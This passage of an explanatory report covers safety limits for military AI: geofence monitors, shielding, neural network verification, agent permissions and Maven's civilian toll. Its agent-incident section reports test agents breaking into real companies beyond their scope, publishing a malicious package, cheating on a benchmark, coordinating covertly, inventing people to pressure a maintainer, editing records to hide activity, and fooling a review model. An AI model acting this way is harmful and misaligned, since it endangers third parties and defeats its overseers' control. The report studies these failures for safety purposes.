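$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 30 \times 0.5 + \frac{30^2}{2 \times 10} = 15 + 45 = 60 \text{ metres}$$

The monitor therefore has to act 60 metres before the boundary. At twice the speed, the drone would need 210 metres to stop. If a tailwind cut its braking to 8 metres per second squared at the original speed, it would need about 71 metres, so a monitor set to act at 60 metres would let it cross the boundary by about 11 metres.

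An aeroplane cannot stop in flight, so its safe controller has to turn it. The radius of a level turn is $v^2/(g \tan\phi)$, where $v$ is the speed, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\phi$ is the angle of bank. A jet flying at 200 metres per second and banked at 60 degrees needs about 2.4 kilometres to turn, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn.

The design suits networks that suppliers replace often, because the monitor does not depend on how the network works. Engineers can install a new network without proving again that the boundary holds, provided the drone itself flies as before. The design is harder to apply to groups of drones. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes a version in which each machine has its own monitor, but engineers must then also consider how the machines affect one another, since two drones that each brake correctly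 at a boundary could still collide.

### The F-16 tests

In September 2024 the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a system of this kind, called Guardrails, on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. A human pilot took the place of the untrusted controller and deliberately tried to break the limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system completed all 14 of its test points over five flights.

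Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with the backup command instead of switching abruptly:

$$u = (1 - \lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \quad \lambda = e^{-\beta h}$$

Here $h$ measures how far the aircraft is from the edge of its safe set, the states from which the backup manoeuvre would stay within all the limits. The constant $\beta$ determines how early the system intervenes. The backup has about 5% of the control when $\beta h$ is 3, half when it is 0.7, and all of it at the edge. The backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude.

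In one test the pilot flew straight at a geofence, a boundary defined by coordinates. The system banked the jet until it was flying alongside the fence, then held it there for about 25 seconds while the pilot tried to roll towards the forbidden side. In another test the jet stayed within its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The system never commanded more than the acceleration limit of 4 g, but the measured load exceeded it by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than they did in the model.

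Even if the fourteen successes were independent, they would rule out only failure rates above about 19%. A mathematical proof that the aircraft cannot leave the safe set is stronger evidence, but it assumes a simplified aircraft and no wind. The overshoots show what happens where the real jet differs from that model. Singletary also runs a company that develops this kind of safety software. Nobody has reported the same tests with a neural network in the pilot's place. The team's earlier tests, also with human commands, used a quadrotor, which is closer to the drone in the example. It stopped before a vertical fence from more than 100 kilometres an hour, or about 28 metres per second.

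Engineers can also build the limits into the network. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (2026) describes two such networks that steered a simulated aircraft off its intended path to avoid geofences.

Mixing commands works for steering, where halfway between two turns is a gentler turn. But a drone cannot partly launch a missile, or choose between two lorries by attacking the point midway between them, so the monitor has to either allow or block such actions.

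### Shielding

Shielding applies the same idea to a policy that chooses among separate actions. A shield is a precomputed rule that removes unsafe actions from the policy's options during training, in use, or both. The workflow in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with a model of the surroundings that includes only what matters for safety. The user states a property, such as "never leave the area", and the probability with which it must hold. Software then works out which actions are acceptable in each state.

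If following lorry B would take the drone outside the permitted area, a shield removes that option. The software can then rescale the remaining probabilities, 90% for following lorry A and 2% for breaking off, to add up to 100%. The probability of following A becomes 0.90/0.92, or about 98%.

The proof covers every policy that the shield allows, including an untrained one. But it depends on knowing how the surroundings respond to each action, and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says this is seldom known in practice. If designers assume that a gust will push the drone over the line on 1% of approaches and the true figure is 5%, the drone will cross five times as often as the proof allows. The paper instead gives the shield a range of probabilities, estimated from samples, and requires safety at the worst values in the range. The guarantee then holds with high confidence,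 as long as the true values lie inside the range.

Shields also need far more computation as the model grows. A map of 1,000 by 1,000 squares, with ten speeds and eight headings, has 80 million states. Adding a second drone squares that number, to 6.4 quadrillion. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) reduces the work by dividing a problem into connected parts, but its conclusion still lists scale as an obstacle.

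### What formal verification proves about a network

Formal verification examines the network itself. A program called a verifier tries to prove that every input in a stated range gives an acceptable output, or to find one that does not. Unlike testing, this can cover a range containing more inputs than anyone could try.

Many verifiers compute lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. These bounds can be too loose. Suppose two neurons both output $x$, which lies between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The difference is always 0, but a verifier that treats the neurons separately can only place it between −1 and 1. If the verifier splits the range of $x$ into halves, the bounds tighten to −0.5 and 0.5. Verifiers keep splitting until they have a proof, find a counterexample or run out of time.

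The annual competition reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows how far verification has progressed. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. That success rate slightly overstates the method's ability, since almost a third of the cases concerned sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and the largest accounted for only 18 cases. A language model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, is about 50 times larger than the largest network tested.

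The ranges of inputs matter as much as the size of the network. One set of cases comes from ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed, so an engineer can describe a dangerous situation as ranges of numbers and seek a proof that covers every case within them.

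Verifiers can prove only much narrower claims about networks that process images. Some of the 2026 cases tested whether an indoor object classifier keeps its answer when the camera moves by up to a hundredth of a millimetre. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers that distance in a third of a microsecond. Other cases let every pixel value change slightly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly. The verifier could prove that it would stay correct on 66.0% of the test images when each pixel value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. A similar network classified 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could prove this for 35.5% with changes of up to 8 steps.

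Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. The runner-up, written with Anthropic's Claude over two months, had none. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but chips round their results, so a case very close to the boundary may give a different result on real hardware.

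A proof that an answer stays the same does not show that it is correct. The classifier that mistakes a lorry carrying drainpipes for a rocket launcher might give that wrong answer for every image within the permitted range, and a verifier could prove that it does. Proving that the classifier never mistakes a civilian lorry for a launcher would require a mathematical description of every possible image of a civilian lorry, which nobody knows how to write. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that complete verification of realistic systems is infeasible, and recommends runtime assurance as a practical complement.

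### Permissions for agents

Software agents have no braking distance, and a separate program can refuse a command before it has any effect. The simplest limit is a list of permitted systems, and a gateway checks the address of every connection against it. Another is a restricted credential, which is a password or digital key that allows only certain operations. For example, an agent that proposes targets could have a credential that lets it read intelligence reports but not send orders to a weapon.

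*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes several levels at which designers can apply least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. They can restrict which tools an agent sees, whether it may use a tool at the current step, and what it may use the tool on. They can also restrict how much data the tool returns and how much authority the agent passes to any helper it starts. For an agent ordered to disable one server, the restriction on what a tool may be used on matters most, because the same "shut down" command would hit the wrong target if sent to any other address.

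Existing products are often less precise. One agent program, IronClaw, offers only four broad permissions for its tools, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Narrow permissions can also block legitimate work. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of a key that can only read one code repository. It would have prevented a particular attack, but the user's next task was to fix a broken build, which requires write access.

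Credentials mainly help on an army's own systems. In an enemy's network the enemy sets the permissions, so an attacking agent needs a limit that its operator controls, such as the gateway's list. A time limit can end an operation, but it has to be short enough for the speed of the software. Ten minutes would have been far too long to contain NotPetya, whereas a cap on the number of machines would not have depended on how fast the malware spread.

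### A test of rules checked before each action

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of such rules in simulated customer service, using a model with 26 billion parameters as the agent. Their software uses a language model to turn a written company policy into fixed rules. A gate then checks each of the agent's actions against those rules without using a model. The gate relies on facts from the tools and the user, and ignores the agent's claims.

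| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: changes that broke policy | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Airline: tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Retail: changes that broke policy | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Retail: tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The violation percentages count only changes that the agent made, such as cancelling a booking. With the gate, the airline agent made 116 changes instead of 353, so part of the improvement came from making fewer changes. It still completed at least as many tasks, because an improper cancellation counted as a failure anyway. Neither difference in completed tasks was statistically significant on a single attempt, but the airline agent was significantly more likely to succeed on two, three or four attempts in a row.

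The drop in completed tasks was much larger in some other tests, at up to 76 percentage points, mainly because these tasks required the agent to act on information it had found by reading. In a banking test, for example, the rules allowed payments only to people whom the user had named or had paid before, so the gate blocked payment of a genuine bill whose account number appeared only in the bill. A cyber agent exploring an unfamiliar network faces much the same problem, because it learns the enemy server's address from files it finds there. A rule strict enough to stop it from attacking an address planted in a file would also stop it from attacking the right one.

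The same banking rule shows that a permitted target may not be the intended one. In 8 of the 288 runs with a planted false instruction, the agent paid someone on the permitted list when the user had not asked it to. The rule worked as written, because it checked who was receiving the money and not whether the user wanted the payment.

Writing the rules was also difficult. The language model turned the instruction to identify a customer before doing anything else into a rule that blocked the tools for identifying customers. When Yu and colleagues switched off their checks for such mistakes, 8 of the 14 airline rules could not work. More than half of the remaining retail violations concerned two parts of the policy that had never become rules. Military rules of engagement are longer and vaguer than a shop's returns policy, so the problems of faulty and missing rules would probably both be worse.

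### What a monitor can observe

All the limits that worked well in these tests compared one known value with another, either a position with a line or an account number with a list. "This building is not a school" is a different kind of condition because no sensor measures it directly. A monitor would have to judge it from images, records or the movement of people, and the network that chose the building had to make the same judgement.

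Using a second network as the monitor may help, but it gives up the main advantage of an outside limit, which is that the check is so simple that its chance of failure, $f$, can be very small. A monitor that recognises 95% of schools has an $f$ of 5%. Smoke that hides a playground from the first network may also hide it from the second, so $f$ could be higher when the first network is wrong.

Experiments with software agents give some idea of how often judgement-based monitors fail. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), an agent that had not seen the policy carried out the forbidden action in more than 98% of the test episodes designed to provoke it. Showing it the policy cut this to about 13% to 15%, and adding a model trained to judge each action cut it to about 8%, still far above one in a thousand. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) makes a similar distinction about automated changes to computer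 systems. A gate can enforce the approval procedure, but any assurance that the change is the right one is only probabilistic.

Sometimes the monitor lacks a fact that somebody else has. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) tested five models on office tasks in which the deciding fact was hidden. In one, a user asks the agent to share a folder with a new engineer, but the personnel department has left a confidential pay document there without informing either the user or the agent. Depending on the model, the agent broke the policy in 54 to 59 of 60 such cases. Across all cases, including harmless ones, a checker limited to the visible content was correct 68.8% of the time, compared with 93.0% for a checker with a database of the hidden facts.

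An army could use the same remedy by giving its monitor a list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. The monitor would then compare coordinates, which it can do reliably. But Wu and Gong wrote their own database, so it was complete and correct, and they describe the conditions as favourable. A real list will have gaps, such as a school that moved into an empty warehouse last month. The people who keep the list must still make uncertain judgements about which sites belong on it, but they make them before an attack, when they have more time and can ask for help. The monitor will then enforce any mistakes in the list.

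The monitor also checks a reported position, which may differ from the true one. If the drone's estimate of its own position is wrong by 200 metres, the drone can fly 200 metres outside the boundary even when the monitor does every calculation correctly.

Even a correct boundary in the right place does not limit who is inside it. In a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre, a square two kilometres on each side contains about 20,000 people. A circle with a radius of 100 metres would contain about 160, but a targeted lorry could drive out of it in seconds. A list of permitted network addresses has the same weakness if a server on it also holds the records of three clinics. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that a system can become dangerous even when every component behaves as intended. For example,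 a missile could hit a bus inside the boundary even if the drone, the monitor and the map all worked correctly.

### Which targeting duties can become limits

Designers can turn parts of each legal duty into a check on something observable. The rest depends on judgement, whether a person or a network exercises it.

| Duty | What a fixed check can enforce | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
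| Distinction | Attack only inside the area, and never within a set distance of a listed protected site | Whether this object is military now, or this person is surrendering |
| Proportionality | No more than a set number of strikes, or a set size of warhead | Whether the expected harm is excessive for the advantage |
| Precaution: verifying the target | Two sensors have reported the target within the last five minutes | Whether the reports are right |
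| Precaution: calling off an attack | Stop when time runs out, contact is lost or an operator sends the order | Whether the target has turned out to be civilian |
| The same duties in a network | Act only on a machine with the listed address and serial number | Who else depends on that machine |

The limits in the middle column can reduce harm considerably. A weapon that switches off after 20 minutes cannot attack a school bus the next morning. But a weapon could pass every check in that column and still make an unlawful attack, so staying within its limits is not enough to meet the duty.

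Richard and colleagues divide the case for trusting a system into a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. For a geofence, the claim might be that the drone never crosses the line at speeds up to 30 metres per second in winds up to a stated strength. The evidence would include a proof of the stopping distance and measurements of the real delay and braking in bad conditions. In the argument, engineers would have to show that the drone in service has the same delay and braking as the one they measured, for instance when it carries a heavier load.

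Testers can then test the limit directly, as the F-16 pilot did. They could replace the network with a program that always flies toward the boundary, from many angles and speeds. If 3,000 sufficiently varied attempts produced no crossing, testers could be 95% confident that the limit fails on fewer than one attempt in 1,000. If the network headed out of the area on 8% of ordinary missions, they would need 37,500 flights to observe as many attempts.

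A list needs a different test. Auditors could pick 300 addresses or protected sites from it at random and establish who uses each one that day. If they found no mistakes, they could say that fewer than 1% of the entries were wrong, but not how many sites were missing from the list. They would have to repeat the audit as tenants moved and hosting companies reassigned addresses. Testers should also count how often a limit blocks a legitimate action, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends, because a unit whose missions often fail because of such blocks will want the limit loosened.

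The army would have to check the judgements in the right-hand column by finding out what each object really was and counting the errors, as it would for the network that chose the target.

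## What AI agents did when they reached systems outside their task

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and a British government institute disclosed that AI agents under test had attacked real organisations unconnected to the tests. Nobody had ordered these attacks. The agents left long records of their actions and written reasoning, so investigators could read what an agent had written about a machine before attacking it. In some cases, they could also rerun the decision to see whether the agent would repeat it.

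### Anthropic's three incidents

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own cyber tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. The six runs affected three organisations.

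All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and it set no limits on where they could search. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had left the internet connection open. Anthropic had also turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to measure what the models could do.

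One exercise involved a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to solve the exercise on the practice system, searched beyond it and found the real company. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the run that Anthropic later studied most closely, it also downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account. In all four runs, the model recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real but continued the attack. Twice it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

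In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found a document telling a fictional company's new developers to install a package from PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package did not exist, so Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious one under that name and wait for the company to install it. Early on, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. It put a lot of effort into opening a PyPI account, and at one point tried to find money for a phone number.

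The package was online for less than an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company whose scanner installed new packages to check them for malware. The scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's database. The model had no information about the company when it published the package.

Any harm to the 15 systems in this incident was collateral damage, because Mythos 5 had aimed the package at someone else. Mythos 5's entry into the security company's database was a wrong-target action. Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems belonged to security firms that deliberately install suspicious packages on isolated machines. The same package could have done much more damage if ordinary companies had installed it.

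The third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, lost its target partway through because the practice machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It looked for another way to finish and scanned about 9,000 targets. It mistook some real machines for other competitors' practice targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the company was real and outside the exercise, and stopped.

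Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. The earliest intrusions dated from April. An army that sent agents into foreign networks could not assume that the victims would tell it about the agents' mistakes.

### OpenAI, the AI Security Institute and Meta

The OpenAI agents were taking ExploitGym, a difficult test in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that when agents got stuck, they began looking for answers on other companies' systems. They broke into many of Hugging Face's servers and took limited private data. They also took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, because the application hosted a related test. CRN's *5 Things To Know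 On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* reports that OpenAI later counted four compromised services in total.

OpenAI intended most of the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face (Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026)).

Investigators later found that the attack could not have helped the agents. Most of them had already obtained the hidden answer by cheating. They had read that the test also checked how an agent found its answer, so they kept looking for a solution that would pass. OpenAI's version of the test did not make that check. The company also found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board.

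The agents also influenced one another. One paused after writing that it should not harm real systems without authorisation. Another then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. Even if an operator gives every agent in a group the same careful orders, some may still act on messages from the others.

OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The first unauthorised message came on 12 May, during training.

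METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, published a review of this incident based on six days at OpenAI, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary, Greenblatt writes that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept the cheated answers. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked the reviewers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, so the review is not an independent check on how the behaviour arose during training.

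The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, disclosed its own case on 4 August. It had run a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, and had given them internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

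In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project to solve the challenge. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

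A day after AISI's announcement, Meta announced that one of its models had hacked another company after accidentally receiving internet access. ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment further.

### Why 6 in 141,006 is not a usable error rate

Six runs in 141,006 is about 4 in 100,000. A standard calculation for six events gives a 95% range of roughly 1.6 to 9.3 in 100,000. This range is less reliable for planning than it looks, because the calculation assumes that every run had a similar chance of going wrong, which was not true of these runs.

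The fault that exposed real companies existed only in some test environments. In a properly sealed exercise, even a very reckless model cannot break into a real company. If only 600 of the 141,006 runs combined an open connection with a target the model could not crack, the rate in those conditions would be 1%. With only 60 such runs, it would be 10%. An agent on a military mission would always have a live connection, so these conditional rates would matter far more to a commander than the overall average.

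The runs also involved different models, exercises and dates, so they were not samples of one operation. Four of the six came from the same exercise and hit the same company, which makes them closer to one error repeated four times than to four separate errors. Irregular could have prevented all four by choosing a different name for its fictional company. Calculating a usable rate for that exercise would require knowing how many times Opus 4.7 attempted it with the real website within reach, and how many of those attempts ended in an attack.

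The average also depends on which runs the investigators count. In August Anthropic discovered that its first search had missed some transcripts, including evidence of a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's machine in January. That brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious. Seven in 481 million is about 1.5 in 100 million, roughly 3,000 times lower than the original figure, although the models had not become any safer between the two calculations.

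Other testers' results differ just as widely. AISI recorded incidents in ten of its 122 runs (8%), about 1,900 times the rate in Anthropic's first review. Nine of the ten occurred in Mythos 5's 43 runs, a rate of 21%. The incidents were not independent, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. The evaluations differed in their tasks, models and internet access, and none resembled a military operation closely enough to be used to estimate its error rate.

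### Why the agents attacked the wrong systems

Anthropic initially argued in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which it said had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. People had made the attacks possible by leaving the connection open, telling the models it was closed, and never saying which systems were in scope.

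Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that testers write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If someone has misconfigured the network, the second sentence is false and gives the model a reason to treat whatever it sees as fake, while the first is still a valid order. A military equivalent would be "do not enter any network except this one" in place of "you can only reach this network".

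In September Anthropic withdrew its earlier explanation, writing that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Its researchers had since replayed the incidents. They restarted a model at a chosen point in the record, sometimes after changing what it had just read, and tallied its next actions. They concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

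#### Mistaken scope

Opus 4.7 best fits the description of an agent that mistook the scope of its task. When researchers stopped the record and questioned the model, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation.

| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% |
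| A record showing a long-established real business | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| An instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

Telling the model that it had no permission removed the error, while more proof that the company was real made almost no difference. This is encouraging for anyone who writes orders, but the operator has to know which system to forbid, and nobody at Anthropic knew about the real company until after the attack.

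Mistakes about scope explain much less of the Hugging Face attack. One OpenAI agent described Hugging Face as a third party and the attack as "arguably unauthorized", then went back to trying to solve its task.

#### Disregard of evidence

Mythos 5 received plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding history. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such a sign in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

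Stronger evidence that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. When it saw signs of a real system just before committing to publish the package, it wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11% without those signs. It continued to act outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without them. It stopped using its original route only when told bluntly that the machine was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

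Instructions also became less effective within a few turns. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since. Its original run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, so an order given at the start of a long mission may have little influence by the time the agent reaches a system outside its task, unless the software keeps repeating the order.

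It is still unclear whether Mythos 5 was mistaken or was finding excuses. Anthropic found weak signs in the model's internal activity of doubts that the model had not written down, but considers this evidence inconclusive. The replays are also limited because they began partway through a run that had already gone wrong, and other models simulated some of the responses and graded many of the results.

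The written reasoning also misled a second model, which Anthropic uses to review transcripts for dangerous behaviour. That model flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, apparently because Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about half. This supports using permission rules that don't depend on an agent's own claims.

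#### Run-to-run variation

In July the research model, the newest of the three, seemed to have behaved best, because it had stopped without prompting when it recognised a real company. Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better.

The replays weakened that suggestion. Each started from the same point and ran for up to ten actions, and the research model stopped in only 5.5% of them. If each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. Either way, the good outcome in July owed a lot to chance.

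Variation is a poor explanation for the attacks themselves. All four Opus 4.7 runs made the same mistake about the same company. When Anthropic replayed the period when the research model tried to work out whether its surroundings were real, the model wrongly decided 75% of the time that they were simulated.

#### Tasks with no way out

In most of these cases, the agents had tasks they could not finish. The research model's target had shut down. No OpenAI model had ever solved the tasks that dominated the message board. AISI had misconfigured some of its prompts, so the agent wrongly believed that every solution lay outside the permitted scope.

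An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target by giving the target another machine's network address. It recognised that the exercise had become impossible and tried to end it, but the command did not work because Anthropic had misconfigured the testing software. The model tried to give up seven more times, then looked for other machines and broke into one belonging to a third party.

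When researchers gave the research model a working option to quit without penalty, it abandoned the task in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. An army could add this option with little effort. The enemy may move or switch off a server before an agent reaches it, and the agent should then be able to report failure. The option would not prevent every attack, since some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

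The set-up made these attacks possible, but the choice of model strongly affected how likely they were. Anthropic built simulated exercises like the one Mythos 5 had faced, in which the only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Software simulated the outside world and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, and the difference between models is more informative than any single rate.

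Anthropic could not find a single cause in training for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It found that it had made the problem worse by leaving out some training exercises that rewarded a model for accepting failure when a task was impossible. Staff had preferred the version trained without them because it was more pleasant to use. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake.

### The Mythos 5.2 test

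Later models improved further. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from a test that Anthropic published in November. The company put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated space for running a model's code, and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

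The test measured whether a model stays inside a boundary. A military cyber agent has to cross boundaries, and its operators may want it to use stolen credentials, but only the enemy's. A model could learn to leave outside passwords alone during ordinary work and still mistake a dental practice's server for the enemy's when ordered to attack. The test did not measure how often it would make that mistake.

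Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The US Army's planned ECHOTRIBBLE agents would be asked to carry out cyberattacks. They would probably also have to run without the filters that protect the public, because an army could not use a filter that blocked the attacks it had ordered. When Anthropic tested its cyber filters on the three incidents first disclosed in July, it found that they would have blocked all three, but they also flagged many actions against the legitimate practice targets.

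Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. A model that suspects a test might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing around it is real. In the simulated exercises that followed the July incidents, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only after writing that at least part of their surroundings was fake. When researchers replaced the real company's name in the research model's record with a fictitious one, the model never stopped its attack. An enemy who knew of this weakness could disguise a real network, such as a hospital's, as a training exercise to get a model to attack it.

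## What AI-assisted targeting has meant for civilians

Anthropic could replay its models' break-ins because it had logged every step. Armed forces rarely publish similar logs of air strikes. They seldom disclose whether AI helped choose a target, and outsiders often have to work out from local reports who was killed. The public record consists of one before-and-after comparison, one leaked error rate, inquiries into a handful of strikes, and some performance figures from soldiers and drone makers.

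### Project Maven in Somalia

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, trains neural networks to spot vehicles, people and other objects in drone and satellite footage. Humans decide what to do about each detection. Palantir's Maven Smart System later put the detections on one screen with radar and other intelligence.

Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined what happened to civilians in Somalia after American special forces there received Maven in December 2017. Shabibi took that date from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* and compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before it and the two years after. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, published the study with The Intercept on 18 November. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the results. The last row of the table is derived from the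 two above it.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to the higher toll per strike. Maven may have contributed to the increase in strikes, because finding more targets more quickly was one of the programme's aims, but commanders could also have ordered more strikes without it.

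The rise in risk per strike is weaker evidence. The shares in the table amount to about nine harmful strikes out of 64 and about 32 out of 153. If the strikes were independent and the real risk had not changed, a gap that wide would appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

The rules had also changed. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, who then headed American special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". Bot Mutiny adds that more junior commanders could now approve strikes and that the military made more use of private contractors. The comparison is hard to interpret because the new rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived,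 so the "before" period mixes strikes under the old and new rules. A fairer comparison would start in April 2017, but would include only eight months without Maven.

Poor human checking could also explain a higher toll. In The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*, a drone pilot who served in Somalia in 2018 recalled "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes". Pentagon investigators accepted that the strike in that title had killed a woman and a child but found that the crew had followed standard procedures, The Intercept (2023) reported.

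Other counts are much lower. The policy institute New America estimated that American strikes in Somalia killed between 6 and 31 civilians during Trump's first term, according to Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025). Airwars' own *US Forces in Somalia* gives a stricter tally of 91 to 167 deaths since 2007, counting only incidents with fair evidence or American confirmation. The study counted at least 104 in four years alone, so it must have included weaker allegations. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad criteria can lead to other countries' strikes being attributed to the United States. However, experts cited by The Intercept think that looser American standards led the military to undercount civilian deaths by classifying some of the dead as combatants.

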